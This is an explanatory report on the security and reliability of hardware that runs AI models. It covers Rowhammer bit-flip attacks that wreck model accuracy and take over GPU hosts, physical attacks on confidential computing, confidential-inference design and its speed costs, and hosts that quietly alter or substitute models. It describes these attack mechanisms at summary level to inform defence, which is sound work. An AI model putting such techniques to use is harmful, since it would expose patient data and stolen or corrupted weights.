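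Even one flip was enough to ruin an AI model. The researchers attacked five image-recognition models whose weights were 16-bit floating-point numbers, in which a normal weight has the size

2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *f*/1024)

where *e* is a five-bit exponent and *f* is a ten-bit fraction. Changing the highest bit of *e* from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which usually multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. The models' average accuracy fell from 71% to about 0.1%. Of the four flips tested, two hit this bit and did nearly all the damage, while the other two hit the fraction and made almost no difference.

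These were fairly old image models, so the exact figures don't apply to a medical chatbot. The attack also required the attacker and victim to take turns on the same GPU, with error correction switched off.

The remedy was to switch on error correction. Lin and colleagues reported the problem to Nvidia on 15 January 2025. Nvidia published a notice on 9 July, according to IUCC's *Nvidia warns its GPUs*, a copy of an article from The Register. NVIDIA's *Security Notice* (2025) correctly called Rowhammer an "industry-wide DRAM issue", DRAM being the type of memory involved. Memory manufacturers share the problem, but Nvidia chooses the memory for its cards and designs the error correction around it, and its customers can do neither.

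Operators had a reason to leave error correction off. Lin and colleagues found that on the A6000 it slowed AI applications by 3% to 10% and took up about 6.5% of the memory. Newer Hopper and Blackwell cards with error correction built into the memory chips switch it on automatically, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. On earlier models, someone has to check that error correction is on.

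It is not always clear who is responsible for switching on error correction. GPUHammer, by Lin and colleagues, notes that Amazon and Google let customers switch it off on rented GPUs. GPUBreach found two unnamed cloud providers that had it off by default. The GPUThor researchers rented three other GPU models from a provider that gave them no way to switch it on, so a customer renting those GPUs could not have followed Nvidia's advice to do so.

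For a setting like this, the cloud platform is the natural party to hold accountable because it controls the machine and knows whether strangers share it. Nvidia could still make the safe setting the default on cards that clouds are likely to rent out. It could also change the driver to place data less predictably in memory. GPUHammer suggests this would make attacks much harder, though it might reduce speed.

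### The attacks that followed

In 2026, two independent teams published GDDRHammer and GeForge, attacks that use memory errors in a GPU to take over the host machine. Both work only when the host's IOMMU is off. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU can reach. According to Schneier in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, it is off in default BIOS settings.

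In GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues took full control of the host even with the IOMMU on. They used bit flips to corrupt the GPU's page tables, which gave an ordinary program access to all of the GPU's memory, and they read a language model's weights from it. They then took over the host by altering data that Nvidia's driver accepts without enough checking. They told Nvidia on 11 November 2025, and Nvidia replied that it might update its existing notice. They later told Google, which paid them a bug bounty of $600.

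Error correction still stopped all of these attacks. GPUThor, from the same University of Toronto group, was much stronger because it accessed the important rows more intensively. The researchers compared it with the earlier attacks on the A6000, using the figures each team had published:

| Attack | Bit flips per gigabyte, error correction off |
|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 |
| GeForge | 18 |
| GPUBreach | 45 |
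| GDDRHammer | 758 |
| GPUThor | 114,488 |

With so many bit flips, two or three sometimes occur in the same 16 bytes. The researchers could turn on error correction only on their own A6000, where they caused 94 errors that the GPU detected but could not correct, and one that it silently "corrected" to a wrong value. The detected errors occurred about once an hour and crashed every program on the GPU. The researchers estimate that repeated attacks would put a cloud machine out of service for about five and a half hours a day.

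They could also take over the host with error correction on. Finding suitable places in memory took about four days, and the attack itself then took less than two minutes. Most of the usable errors required the IOMMU to be off, but the single silent error allowed a takeover even with it on.

Lin and colleagues told Nvidia about GPUThor on 29 April 2026, and also told Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Nvidia issued a notice on 21 August, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. Four days later OSG (2026), a network that pools computing power for research, passed the advice on to the institutions that run its machines. The advice was to switch on both error correction and the IOMMU, watch for memory errors, and review how users share GPUs. OSG warned that a driver update alone would not fully solve the problem. The researchers believe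 a full fix needs new hardware, The Next Web reports.

Nvidia's advice is sensible but leaves gaps. According to OSG, Nvidia expects a properly configured IOMMU to "block or substantially limit" the route to the host. "Limit" is the safer word because the researchers found a silent error, though only one in four banks. The counter for corrected errors also becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops, so an operator who monitors only the counter could miss a long attack.

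GPUThor is a serious problem for cheaper shared GPUs, but it has not yet been shown to threaten the accelerators used to train the largest models. Those generally use a different type of memory, HBM, and the researchers caused no bit flips in the HBM cards they tested. The A100 has error correction of similar strength, so three flips in the wrong place could defeat it as well, if someone found a way to cause them. Nvidia recommends its data-centre products for customers who need more assurance. The test results support that recommendation, although it also steers customers towards more expensive cards.

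The researchers advise against sharing one GPU between customers who don't trust each other. The Next Web points out that following this advice is expensive for clouds that sell GPU time by the hour. The platform, and eventually its customers, would pay for a weakness in a product another company designed.

Nvidia could bear some of the cost through its warranty. A GPU qualifies for replacement after nine uncorrectable errors in one bank, and the researchers' A6000 reached that point within 18 hours. An owner could therefore deliberately wear out a card's spare memory to get a new card.

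### Attacks by someone standing at the machine

An attacker can use Rowhammer remotely, but TEE.fail and Battering RAM, two attacks disclosed in 2025, require physical access to the server. The attacker has to install a device between a memory module and its slot. Both attacks target the protected memory used for confidential computing.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks to the same weakness in how the processor encrypts memory. The same data, at the same address and under the same key, always produces the same encrypted text. TEE.fail records the encrypted text and works out secrets from its patterns. Battering RAM makes several addresses lead to the same physical memory and exploits the repeated patterns that result.

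The flaw is in the main processor's memory encryption, so the company that has to fix it may not be the one that made the accelerator. It still matters for AI because Nvidia's confidential computing assigns one or more whole GPUs to a protected virtual machine that runs on the main processor. If an attacker can extract secrets from that virtual machine, the patient records and model weights passing through it may be exposed even when the GPU works perfectly. If the stolen secret is an attestation key, the attacker may also be able to sign a false statement that the machine is genuine.

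A software patch cannot remove this weakness, because the encryption is built into the processor. An older consumer version of Intel's protected memory varied the encryption with every write and resisted this kind of attack. Intel discontinued that version, partly because it reduced performance. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026.

The chip makers responded to TEE.fail by saying that they do not promise to resist physical attacks of this kind. There is a reasonable case for this position, because a chip maker cannot control who enters a data centre after it has sold the chips, while the cloud platform hires the guards and decides which technicians may open a server. Protecting against every device that someone might attach would also probably make machines slower or more expensive for all customers, including those who trust their cloud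 platform completely.

Confidential computing is supposed to protect customers from the operator, but the operator can open the server more easily than anyone else. If physical attacks are out of scope, a customer is protected from the platform's software and from staff who log in remotely, but not necessarily from a technician with the right device and some time alone with the machine. The customer can't check for such an attack, because an ordinary attestation report can confirm which firmware a chip has loaded but doesn't show whether someone has attached a device to the memory.

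The exclusion therefore seems fair to a cloud platform, which buys the chips and can guard them. It is much less fair to the platform's customers if they have read in the sales material that they no longer need to trust the platform. Chip makers should state the exclusion beside the claim of protection, where a hospital's lawyer would see it, not only in a technical document. The cloud platform then has to take responsibility for what the chip maker excludes, by promising in its contracts who can reach the machines and how it checks them for tampering. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation vouch for the machines, which would at least give the customer a named party to hold to account.

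Chip makers are still responsible for improving the next generation of chips, since a cloud platform cannot redesign a processor's encryption. There is demand for stronger hardware. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank ways of making AI more secure. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for model weights ranked eighth. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services, though the paper was independently reviewed.

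A hospital that runs an AI appliance on its own premises can guard it there, but cannot tell whether someone tampered with it before delivery. The hospital depends on the company that assembled the appliance for that assurance.

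## How are customers' data and model weights protected on rented machines?

A hospital that owns its AI appliance at least controls the room where it stands, but when the hospital rents a machine, another company controls the room. Both the hospital and the model developer then need protection from that company, because the hospital wants to keep its patients' records private and the developer wants to stop anyone from copying its weights.

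Customers' data and model weights can be encrypted in storage and on the network, but an accelerator normally computes on unencrypted numbers. Asad and Grunseid (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the prompt, the answer and the weights all sit unencrypted in memory during inference. The cloud platform's administrators, or an intruder who took over its host software, could read them.

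### Keeping tenants apart

A cloud platform's ordinary protections, such as virtual machines and the GPU's page tables, mainly separate tenants from one another. The flaws in Nvidia's container software and the Rowhammer attacks broke this kind of separation. LeftoverLocals, which researchers disclosed in January 2024, was a simpler flaw in which the affected chips did not clear their memory between users.

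A GPU has a small, fast area called local memory, where a program keeps the numbers it is working on. When the program finishes, the next one gets the same area. The affected chips did not erase the old numbers first, so an attacker could run a program that copied them.

Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) demonstrates that an attacker could follow another user's conversation with a language model on the same GPU, even when the two users were in separate containers. On one AMD graphics card, the attacker could recover about 5.5 megabytes each time the GPU ran a job. Language models are particularly exposed because they spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which uses local memory heavily.

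The flaw affected chips from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. According to CERT/CC, which coordinates vulnerability reports, the researchers did not observe it on Nvidia devices but believed it could affect some data-centre systems. Most rented accelerators are Nvidia's, so this flaw probably posed little risk to the hospital's records.

Only the chip makers could fix the cause, and by early 2024 their progress was uneven. Imagination had released a fix in December 2023. Qualcomm had patched some devices but had not given a complete list of those still affected, according to TechRepublic's *Attackers Could Eavesdrop on AI Conversations on GPUs*. Apple's newest chips were safe, but a MacBook Air with the older M2 chip was still vulnerable on 16 January. AMD planned a new operating mode for March. Trail of Bits recommended that chip makers clear local memory automatically between jobs,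 according to Tom's Guide's *Hackers can use this flaw to obtain leftover AI data*. Automatic clearing is better than an optional mode because it doesn't depend on an operator switching it on.

Even perfect isolation between tenants would not protect them from the cloud platform, because the platform runs the software that enforces the isolation. Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes a model developer's confidential product, states that without confidential computing, the infrastructure provider can read anything in the host's memory.

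### Confidential inference, step by step

Confidential inference uses confidential computing to run a model inside a protected area, which engineers call a trusted execution environment. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties that this area can offer. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read its contents. Integrity means, among other things, that an answer came from running the stated program on the stated input. A hospital, for example, needs both, because an operator who could not read patient records but could swap the model would still endanger patients.

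Suppose the hospital's model developer rents a machine like the one Asad and Grunseid tested, with Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. A confidential request could then work as follows:

1. The developer encrypts its weights and sends them to the cloud platform, which stores a file it cannot read.
2. The platform starts a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts. The platform's own software never holds the key. The GPU starts in its confidential mode.
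3. The processor and the GPU each produce a signed attestation report. The developer's key server checks both reports, including the fingerprint of the serving software, and then releases the key to the weights.
4. The hospital's application also checks the reports. It encrypts the patient's record so that only the protected virtual machine can open it.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and the record and runs the model. The hardware encrypts whatever passes between the processor and the GPU, or from one GPU to another.
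6. The virtual machine encrypts the answer and sends it back to the application.

Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* argues that attestation has to be mutual when the model is proprietary and the data is private. If only the developer checked the machine, the model's weights would be safe, but a hospital supplying the data would have to trust someone else's assurance that its records were protected.

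A report can be valid even if the software misuses data. In this example, the developer's serving software could secretly copy every prompt to the developer's own servers, and the signatures would still be valid. The hospital therefore needs the developer to publish the software or let someone the hospital trusts inspect it.

Confidential inference also makes abuse and faults harder to investigate, since engineers can no longer look at the requests. Gekker and colleagues list monitoring and incident response among the obstacles that keep companies from using it in production. One partial solution is to run the checks inside the confidential system. Google does this in its own system, where a filter in a protected area checks responses for policy violations and copyrighted text before they reach the user.

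### Whom users still have to trust

The existing systems differ most in who could still read the data if they chose to.

| System | Main hardware | Whom the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute in Apple's data centres | Apple chips | Apple, which designs the chips, runs the servers and writes the software |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud | Nvidia GPUs, Intel processors, Google's Titan security chip | Apple for the software, and the three suppliers for the hardware |
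| Google Private AI Compute | Google TPUs, AMD processors | Google as an organisation, and AMD |
| Confidential machines on Microsoft Azure | Processors and GPUs from outside chip makers | The chip makers, and whoever wrote the software inside |
| Amazon's Nitro Enclaves | Amazon's own Nitro system | Amazon, and whoever wrote the software inside |

Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 to run Gemini models on data from people's phones. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) claims that a user's data is unavailable to anyone else, "including Google". The security company NCC Group, which Google hired to review the system, found strong protection against a rogue employee but not against Google as a whole (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, 2025).

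A central service called Borg Prime checks the attestation reports of Google's servers and issues tokens to those that pass. Google could have Borg Prime issue a token to an altered server that sent copies of the data elsewhere. Google also designs the TPUs, so it could build a leak into the chip. Anderson and colleagues regard some power of this kind as unavoidable. Mathematical methods exist for computing on data that stays encrypted, but they can handle only small tasks, such as producing a digital signature. Running a modern model takes millions to billions of times more computation.

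NCC Group's review took 100 person-days and did not cover the AMD platform on which Google's front-end servers run. The reviewers also found that an attacker might unmask a user by timing the traffic through a relay that hides internet addresses, though they rated this hard to exploit. Google replied that such timing is difficult because many users send traffic at once. At launch, Google published fingerprints of its server software but did not plan to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence until a later release. Google's wording about itself was therefore too strong, and "including Google's employees" would have been closer to the reviewers' finding.

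Apple also used to fill every role in its own system. In June 2026, it announced that it would also use Google's servers (MacRumors, *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers*, 2026), which contain NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains how the company intends to keep the same promises in another company's data centers. Apple approves all the software, and its phones will not send data to a server running anything else. Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of every machine, so that nobody can add one unnoticed.

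The most useful idea in Apple's design is to base software attestation on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for any hardware that could leak users' data if an attacker corrupted it. An attacker who stole one vendor's secret key should then be unable to pass off altered software as genuine. Google's system doesn't divide trust this way, since Google controls the final check. But the description of Apple's design comes from Apple itself, and the company planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview. Apple promises to publish all the software and give researchers access to live machines, which would let others test its claims.

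Microsoft and Amazon are at an earlier stage with the largest models. Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring confidential computing to production inference. Both clouds already rent out the necessary components. Outside companies make the chips on Azure, so a customer can at least get an attestation signed by someone other than Microsoft. Amazon designs Nitro itself, so its customers are in a position more like that of Google's users.

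*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), sets out design principles and security risks for such a system. Anthropic summarises the aim as making data readable only on servers that can prove they are trustworthy, and gives the security of its weights as one of two main reasons. This is a design, not a service that the hospital can buy. The LessWrong post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* puts the chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic launch one by mid-2027 at about 70%. That is one writer's forecast, but the companies do have an incentive, since a single investment would protect both customers' prompts and the developer's weights, its most valuable property.

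### What the protection costs in speed

Cloud customers would have good reason to refuse confidential computing if it halved the speed of their models. Asad and Grunseid measured the slowdown on a server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs by running the same work with confidential computing on and off.

| Work | Approximate loss |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
| Inference on one GPU, tuned software | Under 1% |
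| Inference with a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs, tuned | 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs, tuned | 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The calculations themselves hardly slow down. Much of the loss comes from sending commands to the GPU, because confidential mode encrypts the channel that carries them. Each command takes 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45, a difference of about 12. To produce the next token, the serving software may send nearly 200 commands, so the extra time per step is roughly

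extra time ≈ number of commands × 12 microseconds

In a test with vLLM, a widely used serving program, confidential mode made each step about 50% longer, increasing it from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds. The extra 2.3 milliseconds matches the formula's result for about 185 commands. The remedy is to record the whole sequence of commands once and send it as a single command. In a simplified test program, this cut the time from 2.4 times normal to 1.04 times normal.

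Waiting also slows the GPU considerably in confidential mode. Serving software usually reads each new token back from the GPU while the next calculation is running, but in confidential mode the GPU has to stop until the token has been transferred. Asad and Grunseid removed this delay with software changes, some based on patches from Nvidia, but the standard versions of the serving programs did not yet include them. The slowdown therefore depends a good deal on whoever runs the model. Even when the cloud platform's confidential hardware is sound, the hospital's developer can lose a third of its speed by using software without these changes.

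When several GPUs share a model, they also have to encrypt everything they send to one another, and software changes can't remove this requirement. Most of this traffic occurs while the model processes the prompt, so the performance loss is proportionally greatest for short answers. With prompts of about 1,000 tokens on eight GPUs, the loss was 14% for answers of 256 tokens and about 1% for answers of 2,048. A hospital generating brief summaries would see a loss closer to 14%.

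Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, and they did not test whether the protection works. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), researchers at Mozilla, got worse results on an older chip in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. They rented a single H100 from Google Cloud and ran two smaller models. The first token took 22% longer to arrive with one model and 28% longer with the other.

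Total output fell 15% for the smaller model, from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second, and 17% for the larger, from 994 to 820. The paper reports higher losses, 17.7% and 21.1%, because Wang and colleagues divide the difference by the slower speed. They also found that the larger model stopped getting faster at 32 simultaneous requests, compared with about 40 in normal mode. They advise reserving 15% to 25% more capacity from the start.

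The two sets of measurements may be compatible. Wang and colleagues did not investigate what caused the slowdown they measured, and untuned software could account for much of it. A developer planning a service should probably assume Mozilla's figures and treat the 1.5% to 3% as a target.

### Why training lags behind

Training requires accelerators to communicate far more than inference does, because they have to pool their results after every step. On eight GPUs in one machine, Asad and Grunseid attribute the entire 10–13% loss to encrypting this traffic. The loss was larger when training with 8-bit numbers, which developers use to save time. Each step took 24% longer, because the calculations got shorter but much of the communication did not.

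The difficulty is greater for large training runs, which use thousands of accelerators in many machines. Normally a network card can write straight into a GPU's memory. Confidential mode blocks this on Nvidia's current hardware, so data must travel from the GPU to its processor, across the network to another processor, and on to the other GPU. The encrypted link between processor and GPU carries only about 10 gigabytes per second, because one processor core does all the encryption for each GPU. Asad and Grunseid did not measure training across machines, where the overhead would probably be much higher than 13%.

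A new industry standard called TDISP could remove the detour by including both the GPU and the network card in the protected area. It needs support from the makers of processors, GPUs and network cards, so neither a developer nor a cloud platform can supply it alone. The system that Asad and Grunseid tested did not yet have the necessary hardware and drivers.

Confidential mode also turns off the tools that show engineers in detail what a GPU is doing, because they could leak protected data. Without these tools, it is much harder to find out why a training run is failing.

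There has also been less commercial pressure to protect training than inference. Hospitals and banks ask for protection of the prompts they send, but in training the developer is the only customer with secrets to protect. It may also rent whole clusters and feel that it knows the company it rents from. Gekker and colleagues argue that this leaves a serious gap, since training systems hold private datasets, new techniques and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. A thief who took one of the last checkpoints would have nearly the finished model, so encrypting the weights only when the model goes into service would then be of little use.

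### Weights and the strongest attackers

The protection model weights need depends on who wants to steal them. In 2024 the research institute RAND proposed five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker it should be likely to stop.

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who take easy opportunities |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state cyber units in their routine operations |
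| SL5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority |

A developer can take most of the measures at the lower levels itself. It can store fewer copies of the weights, limit which employees can access them and watch for unusual downloads. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* also recommends that no single person have lasting access to critical systems. An engineer who needs access has to give a reason, and a colleague approves it for a limited time. Anthropic would apply this rule to every system that trains or hosts an advanced model. If the model runs on rented machines, some of those systems belong to the cloud platform, so the developer depends on the platform to follow the rule too.

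At the upper levels, the developer depends much more on its suppliers. Even a developer that is legally responsible for protecting its weights cannot encrypt the memory of someone else's chip or vet the technicians who replace the chip when it fails. Current confidential computing may not be enough. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered it as a way for rival countries to test each other's models without revealing secrets, but warned that existing AI chips might not withstand a well-resourced state. The physical attacks that researchers published a year later suggest that this warning was justified.

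Gekker and colleagues describe a secure weight module that SL5 might require, a sealed device that would store the weights and run the model. It would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions, and it would only accept requests and return answers. The weights would sit in their own section of memory, with no path to the output. If someone tried to open the case, the device would detect it and erase its secrets.

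Nobody sells such a device for AI models. Existing standards for tamper-resistant hardware were not written to cover attacks by hostile states, and leading firms estimate that the necessary protection would take 18 months to four years to develop. The complete module is probably several years away. A chip maker would have to design most of it, and a cloud platform would have to fit it into data centres built around ordinary GPUs. Even then, the sealed case would not stop a competitor from asking the model many questions and training a copy on the answers.

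Developers also cannot test for SL5 security on their own. Gekker and colleagues say that commercial security firms can imitate criminal groups and some state units, but that none can fully simulate the strongest states. They propose that governments do this testing or assist with it. An outside party would then have to enter the cloud platform's buildings, as well as the developer's offices, to verify SL5.

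### What OpenAI asked its suppliers for

In May 2024, OpenAI listed six security measures it needed for AI infrastructure. The list is one of the clearer statements of what a developer wants from its suppliers, because OpenAI could not have delivered most of the measures alone. The July 2026 agenda by Gekker and colleagues can be used to judge how much progress suppliers had made two years later.

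| OpenAI's measure | Who mainly has to deliver it | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted computing for accelerators | Chip makers | On sale, and usable for inference; training is well behind |
| Isolation of networks and tenants | Cloud platforms and chip makers | GPUs can encrypt traffic inside one machine; links between machines are still a problem |
| Stronger operational and physical security in data centres | Cloud platforms | Individual efforts such as Apple's ledger of machines; no proven defence against the strongest states |
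| Audits designed for AI | Standards bodies and auditors | Many standards, few practical ways to check that a company follows them |
| AI for cyber defence | Developers, with security firms | Capable models, but the code they write is often insecure |
| Resilience, redundancy and research | All of them | No dedicated body through which the companies share incidents |

Trusted computing has made the clearest progress. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all now offer some form of it, and Google DeepMind's safety framework specifies confidential computing for its highest-risk models. But each supplier has its own form of attestation, so a developer that rents from three clouds may have to build three systems for checking machines and managing keys. Gekker and colleagues call for a common format, which the chip makers could agree on with fairly little effort.

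Audits have improved less than one might expect from the number of published standards. Gekker and colleagues complain that regulators and companies still lack reliable ways to test compliance, and that a company using someone else's AI often cannot judge how secure its supplier is. The Cloud Security Alliance's certification helps with this, but an auditor's certificate for a cloud platform does not show that a particular chip would withstand an attack by a state.

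More than 20 experts ranked confidential computing high on the agenda two years after OpenAI asked for it, so they evidently did not consider the job finished. The agenda is an imperfect measure of suppliers' progress, because it records what the experts thought most needed doing and does not go through OpenAI's list item by item. Suppliers may also have done work for OpenAI that neither side has made public.

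### Trust moves to the chip maker

When confidential computing works, the cloud platform can run the hospital's chatbot without being able to read the records or copy the weights. The hospital and the developer then rely on the company that put the secret key in the chip, signed the firmware and issued the certificates. Anderson and colleagues write in their review of Google's system that, for the foreseeable future, users must trust the vendor of the hardware that does the processing. That vendor could add a hidden channel to the chip, and no attestation report would reveal it, because the same vendor vouches for the report.

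The hospital is usually better off trusting the chip maker than the cloud platform. A cloud platform has thousands of staff near the machines every day and can be ordered to hand over data. A chip maker generally has no access to a machine after selling it, and would have to plan a betrayal years in advance, in a product that many experts take apart. But a cloud platform's mistake affects only its own customers, while a flaw in a common accelerator affects every cloud that uses it.

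When the same company makes the chips and runs the cloud, customers can't shift their trust from the cloud platform to a separate chip maker. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Nitro system give useful protection from individual employees to customers, who still have to trust Google or Amazon itself. Apple's use of two independent vendors looks like the better approach for anyone who can afford it.

Customers always have to place some trust in the cloud platform. The platform must guard against physical attacks such as TEE.fail, which the chip makers' promises don't cover. It can also switch the machine off, because confidential computing keeps data secret but does not guarantee that the service stays available.

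## Who answers when the same model behaves differently on different hardware or hosts?

A rented machine can keep a hospital's records secret and still run the model badly. The developer tests its model with particular software, settings and chips, but an outside inference host may change all of these while keeping the model's name. Some of the resulting differences are harmless rounding, but others come from mistakes or from cost-saving changes that the host did not mention.

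### Rounding and the order of addition

Accelerators save time and memory by storing numbers in short formats. A common one, bfloat16, keeps only eight significant binary digits, so between 16 and 32 it can represent only multiples of 0.125.

Suppose a model is stating how often a patient should take a tablet, and it scores "daily" at 20.00 and "weekly" at 20.06. The closest values to 20.06 that bfloat16 can represent are 20.000 and 20.125, so 20.06 is rounded to 20.000 and the two words tie. If the software breaks ties by choosing the word that comes first in its vocabulary, it may write "daily" where a machine using a more precise format would have written "weekly".

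Rounding also makes the order of addition matter. In bfloat16, (20 + 0.05) + 0.05 gives 20, because rounding drops each 0.05, but 20 + (0.05 + 0.05) gives 20.125. Accelerators usually keep running totals in a more precise format, which makes these errors much smaller but doesn't remove them. The order depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the host groups together, so a doctor may get a different answer at a busy time of day.

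Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite a test in which engineers gave a large Qwen model the same prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, even though the software always chose the top-scoring token. The number format makes a large difference. FP16 and bfloat16 both use 16 bits, but FP16 values are eight times closer together and cover a narrower range. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared the two formats on four models with 7 or 8 billion weights and found that the probability of the leading token varied about 5 to 11 times as much in bfloat16 as in FP16. Many of the resulting changes don't matter, since an answer that says "that" instead of "the" is usually just as correct.

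Rounding differences can change a model's answer without anyone having made a mistake. A host can use "batch-invariant" software, which adds numbers in the same order however many requests it handles together. This software is somewhat slower, and it guarantees identical answers only while the model, software and type of chip stay the same. A model that scores "daily" and "weekly" almost equally when asked how often to take a drug is a poor guide to dosing on any chip, and the developer has to fix that.

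### Three faults at Anthropic

Anthropic runs its Claude models on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. It sells the models through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and its own service, and aims for the same quality everywhere. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes its failure to meet that aim in August and September 2025 to one routing mistake and two faults on TPUs.

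| Fault | Began | Models affected | Anthropic's repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | New routing from 4 September, complete on all platforms by 18 September |
| A wrong setting on TPU servers put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Reversed on 2 September |
| A compiler error dropped the most probable token | 25–26 August | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | Reversed between 4 and 12 September for Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3, and later for Sonnet 4 as a precaution |

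The third fault best illustrates how responsibility can span companies. Anthropic's software calculated the probability of each token in bfloat16, but XLA, the Google compiler that produces instructions for its TPUs, converted some steps to a 32-bit format to save time. Steps that should have identified the same token as the most probable could then identify different ones, and the most probable token was sometimes missing from the list of candidates.

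Anthropic noticed missing tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers corrected the mismatch in precision and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a second error, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. This method returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The error also came and went depending on whether debugging tools were on.

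Google's engineers had developed the approximate method and were responsible for fixing the compiler. But Anthropic had chosen the method for its speed, and could protect its users without waiting for Google by switching to an exact one. It switched and found that the exact method was no longer much slower. A developer can't be expected to find every error in a chip maker's tools, but it does have to test the model's output on each type of chip it uses.

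Users began complaining in early August, before Anthropic's tests had detected the faults, and Anthropic opened an investigation late that month. The tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic's privacy rules, which offer the kind of protection a hospital wants for its records, also made the faults harder to find by limiting which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic published its account on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began.

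The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic raised this to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. On Amazon Bedrock the share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18%, and the two TPU faults did not affect outside platforms. A hospital that used Claude through Amazon would therefore have had better service than one that bought it directly from Anthropic, which weakens the case for treating the developer's own service as the standard for judging other hosts.

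Anthropic also states that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Its customers have to trust this claim unless someone outside the company can test it.

### Compression by hosts

Hosts of open models, whose weights anyone can download, have a strong incentive to quantise them. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the host needs fewer accelerators. Careful quantisation may do little harm, but customers can't judge the risk if the host doesn't tell them the model has been quantised.

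Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, checked 31 endpoints, each of them one company's hosted copy of one model. Nine companies ran these copies of four Llama models, whose original weights Meta had published. The researchers collected about ten answers to each prompt from the host and from the original weights. They then counted the positions at which two answers had the same character, and calculated:

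distance = (average agreement among the host's answers) + (average agreement among the original's answers) − 2 × (average agreement between the two)

If the host runs the original model, the result should be close to zero. A host passed if it matched the weights at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision, so ordinary rounding to 16 bits did not cause it to fail.

Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed. Perplexity failed every test and Amazon Bedrock had the next most failures, while Microsoft Azure and Together AI passed them all. Liang co-founded Together AI, though the researchers did not share their results with any host before publication. Only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that could alter the answers. Together AI said it used quantisation, and Fireworks said it reused stored answers for similar questions.

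The test shows that a host's answers differ, but not why or whether they are worse. Distance was only moderately related to accuracy on programming tasks. The results date from summer 2024, so they are no guide to which host a hospital should choose now.

Later audits suggest that undisclosed changes are still common. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints at ten hosts for more than four months, requesting one token in reply and the probabilities of the leading candidates. A lasting shift in those probabilities indicates that the host has changed something. They found 36 probable changes across six of the hosts, including 11 at Chutes and 9 at Fireworks. The method can't distinguish between possible causes such as compression, new chips and software upgrades.

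The worst results come from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined three services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. On questions from a US medical licensing exam, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. In 11 of 24 cases, a test that identifies models by their style of answering pointed to a different model from the one advertised. The resellers may therefore have been substituting other models, which is more serious than compressing the advertised one. A hospital is unlikely to buy from such a reseller knowingly, but a small software supplier looking for cheap access might.

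### Wrong settings

A host can have the right weights at full precision and still run them badly. Two of the most important settings are temperature, which determines how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one, and top-p, which excludes the least probable tokens. The software also needs the right chat template, which marks where the instructions, the user's message and the model's answer begin and end.

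Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, started comparing hosts after users complained that Kimi scored worse on some than on others. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of the complaints to wrong temperature and top-p settings. Moonshot required the correct values on its own service. It then found further differences across many different hosts, which it attributed to how they had set up their software.

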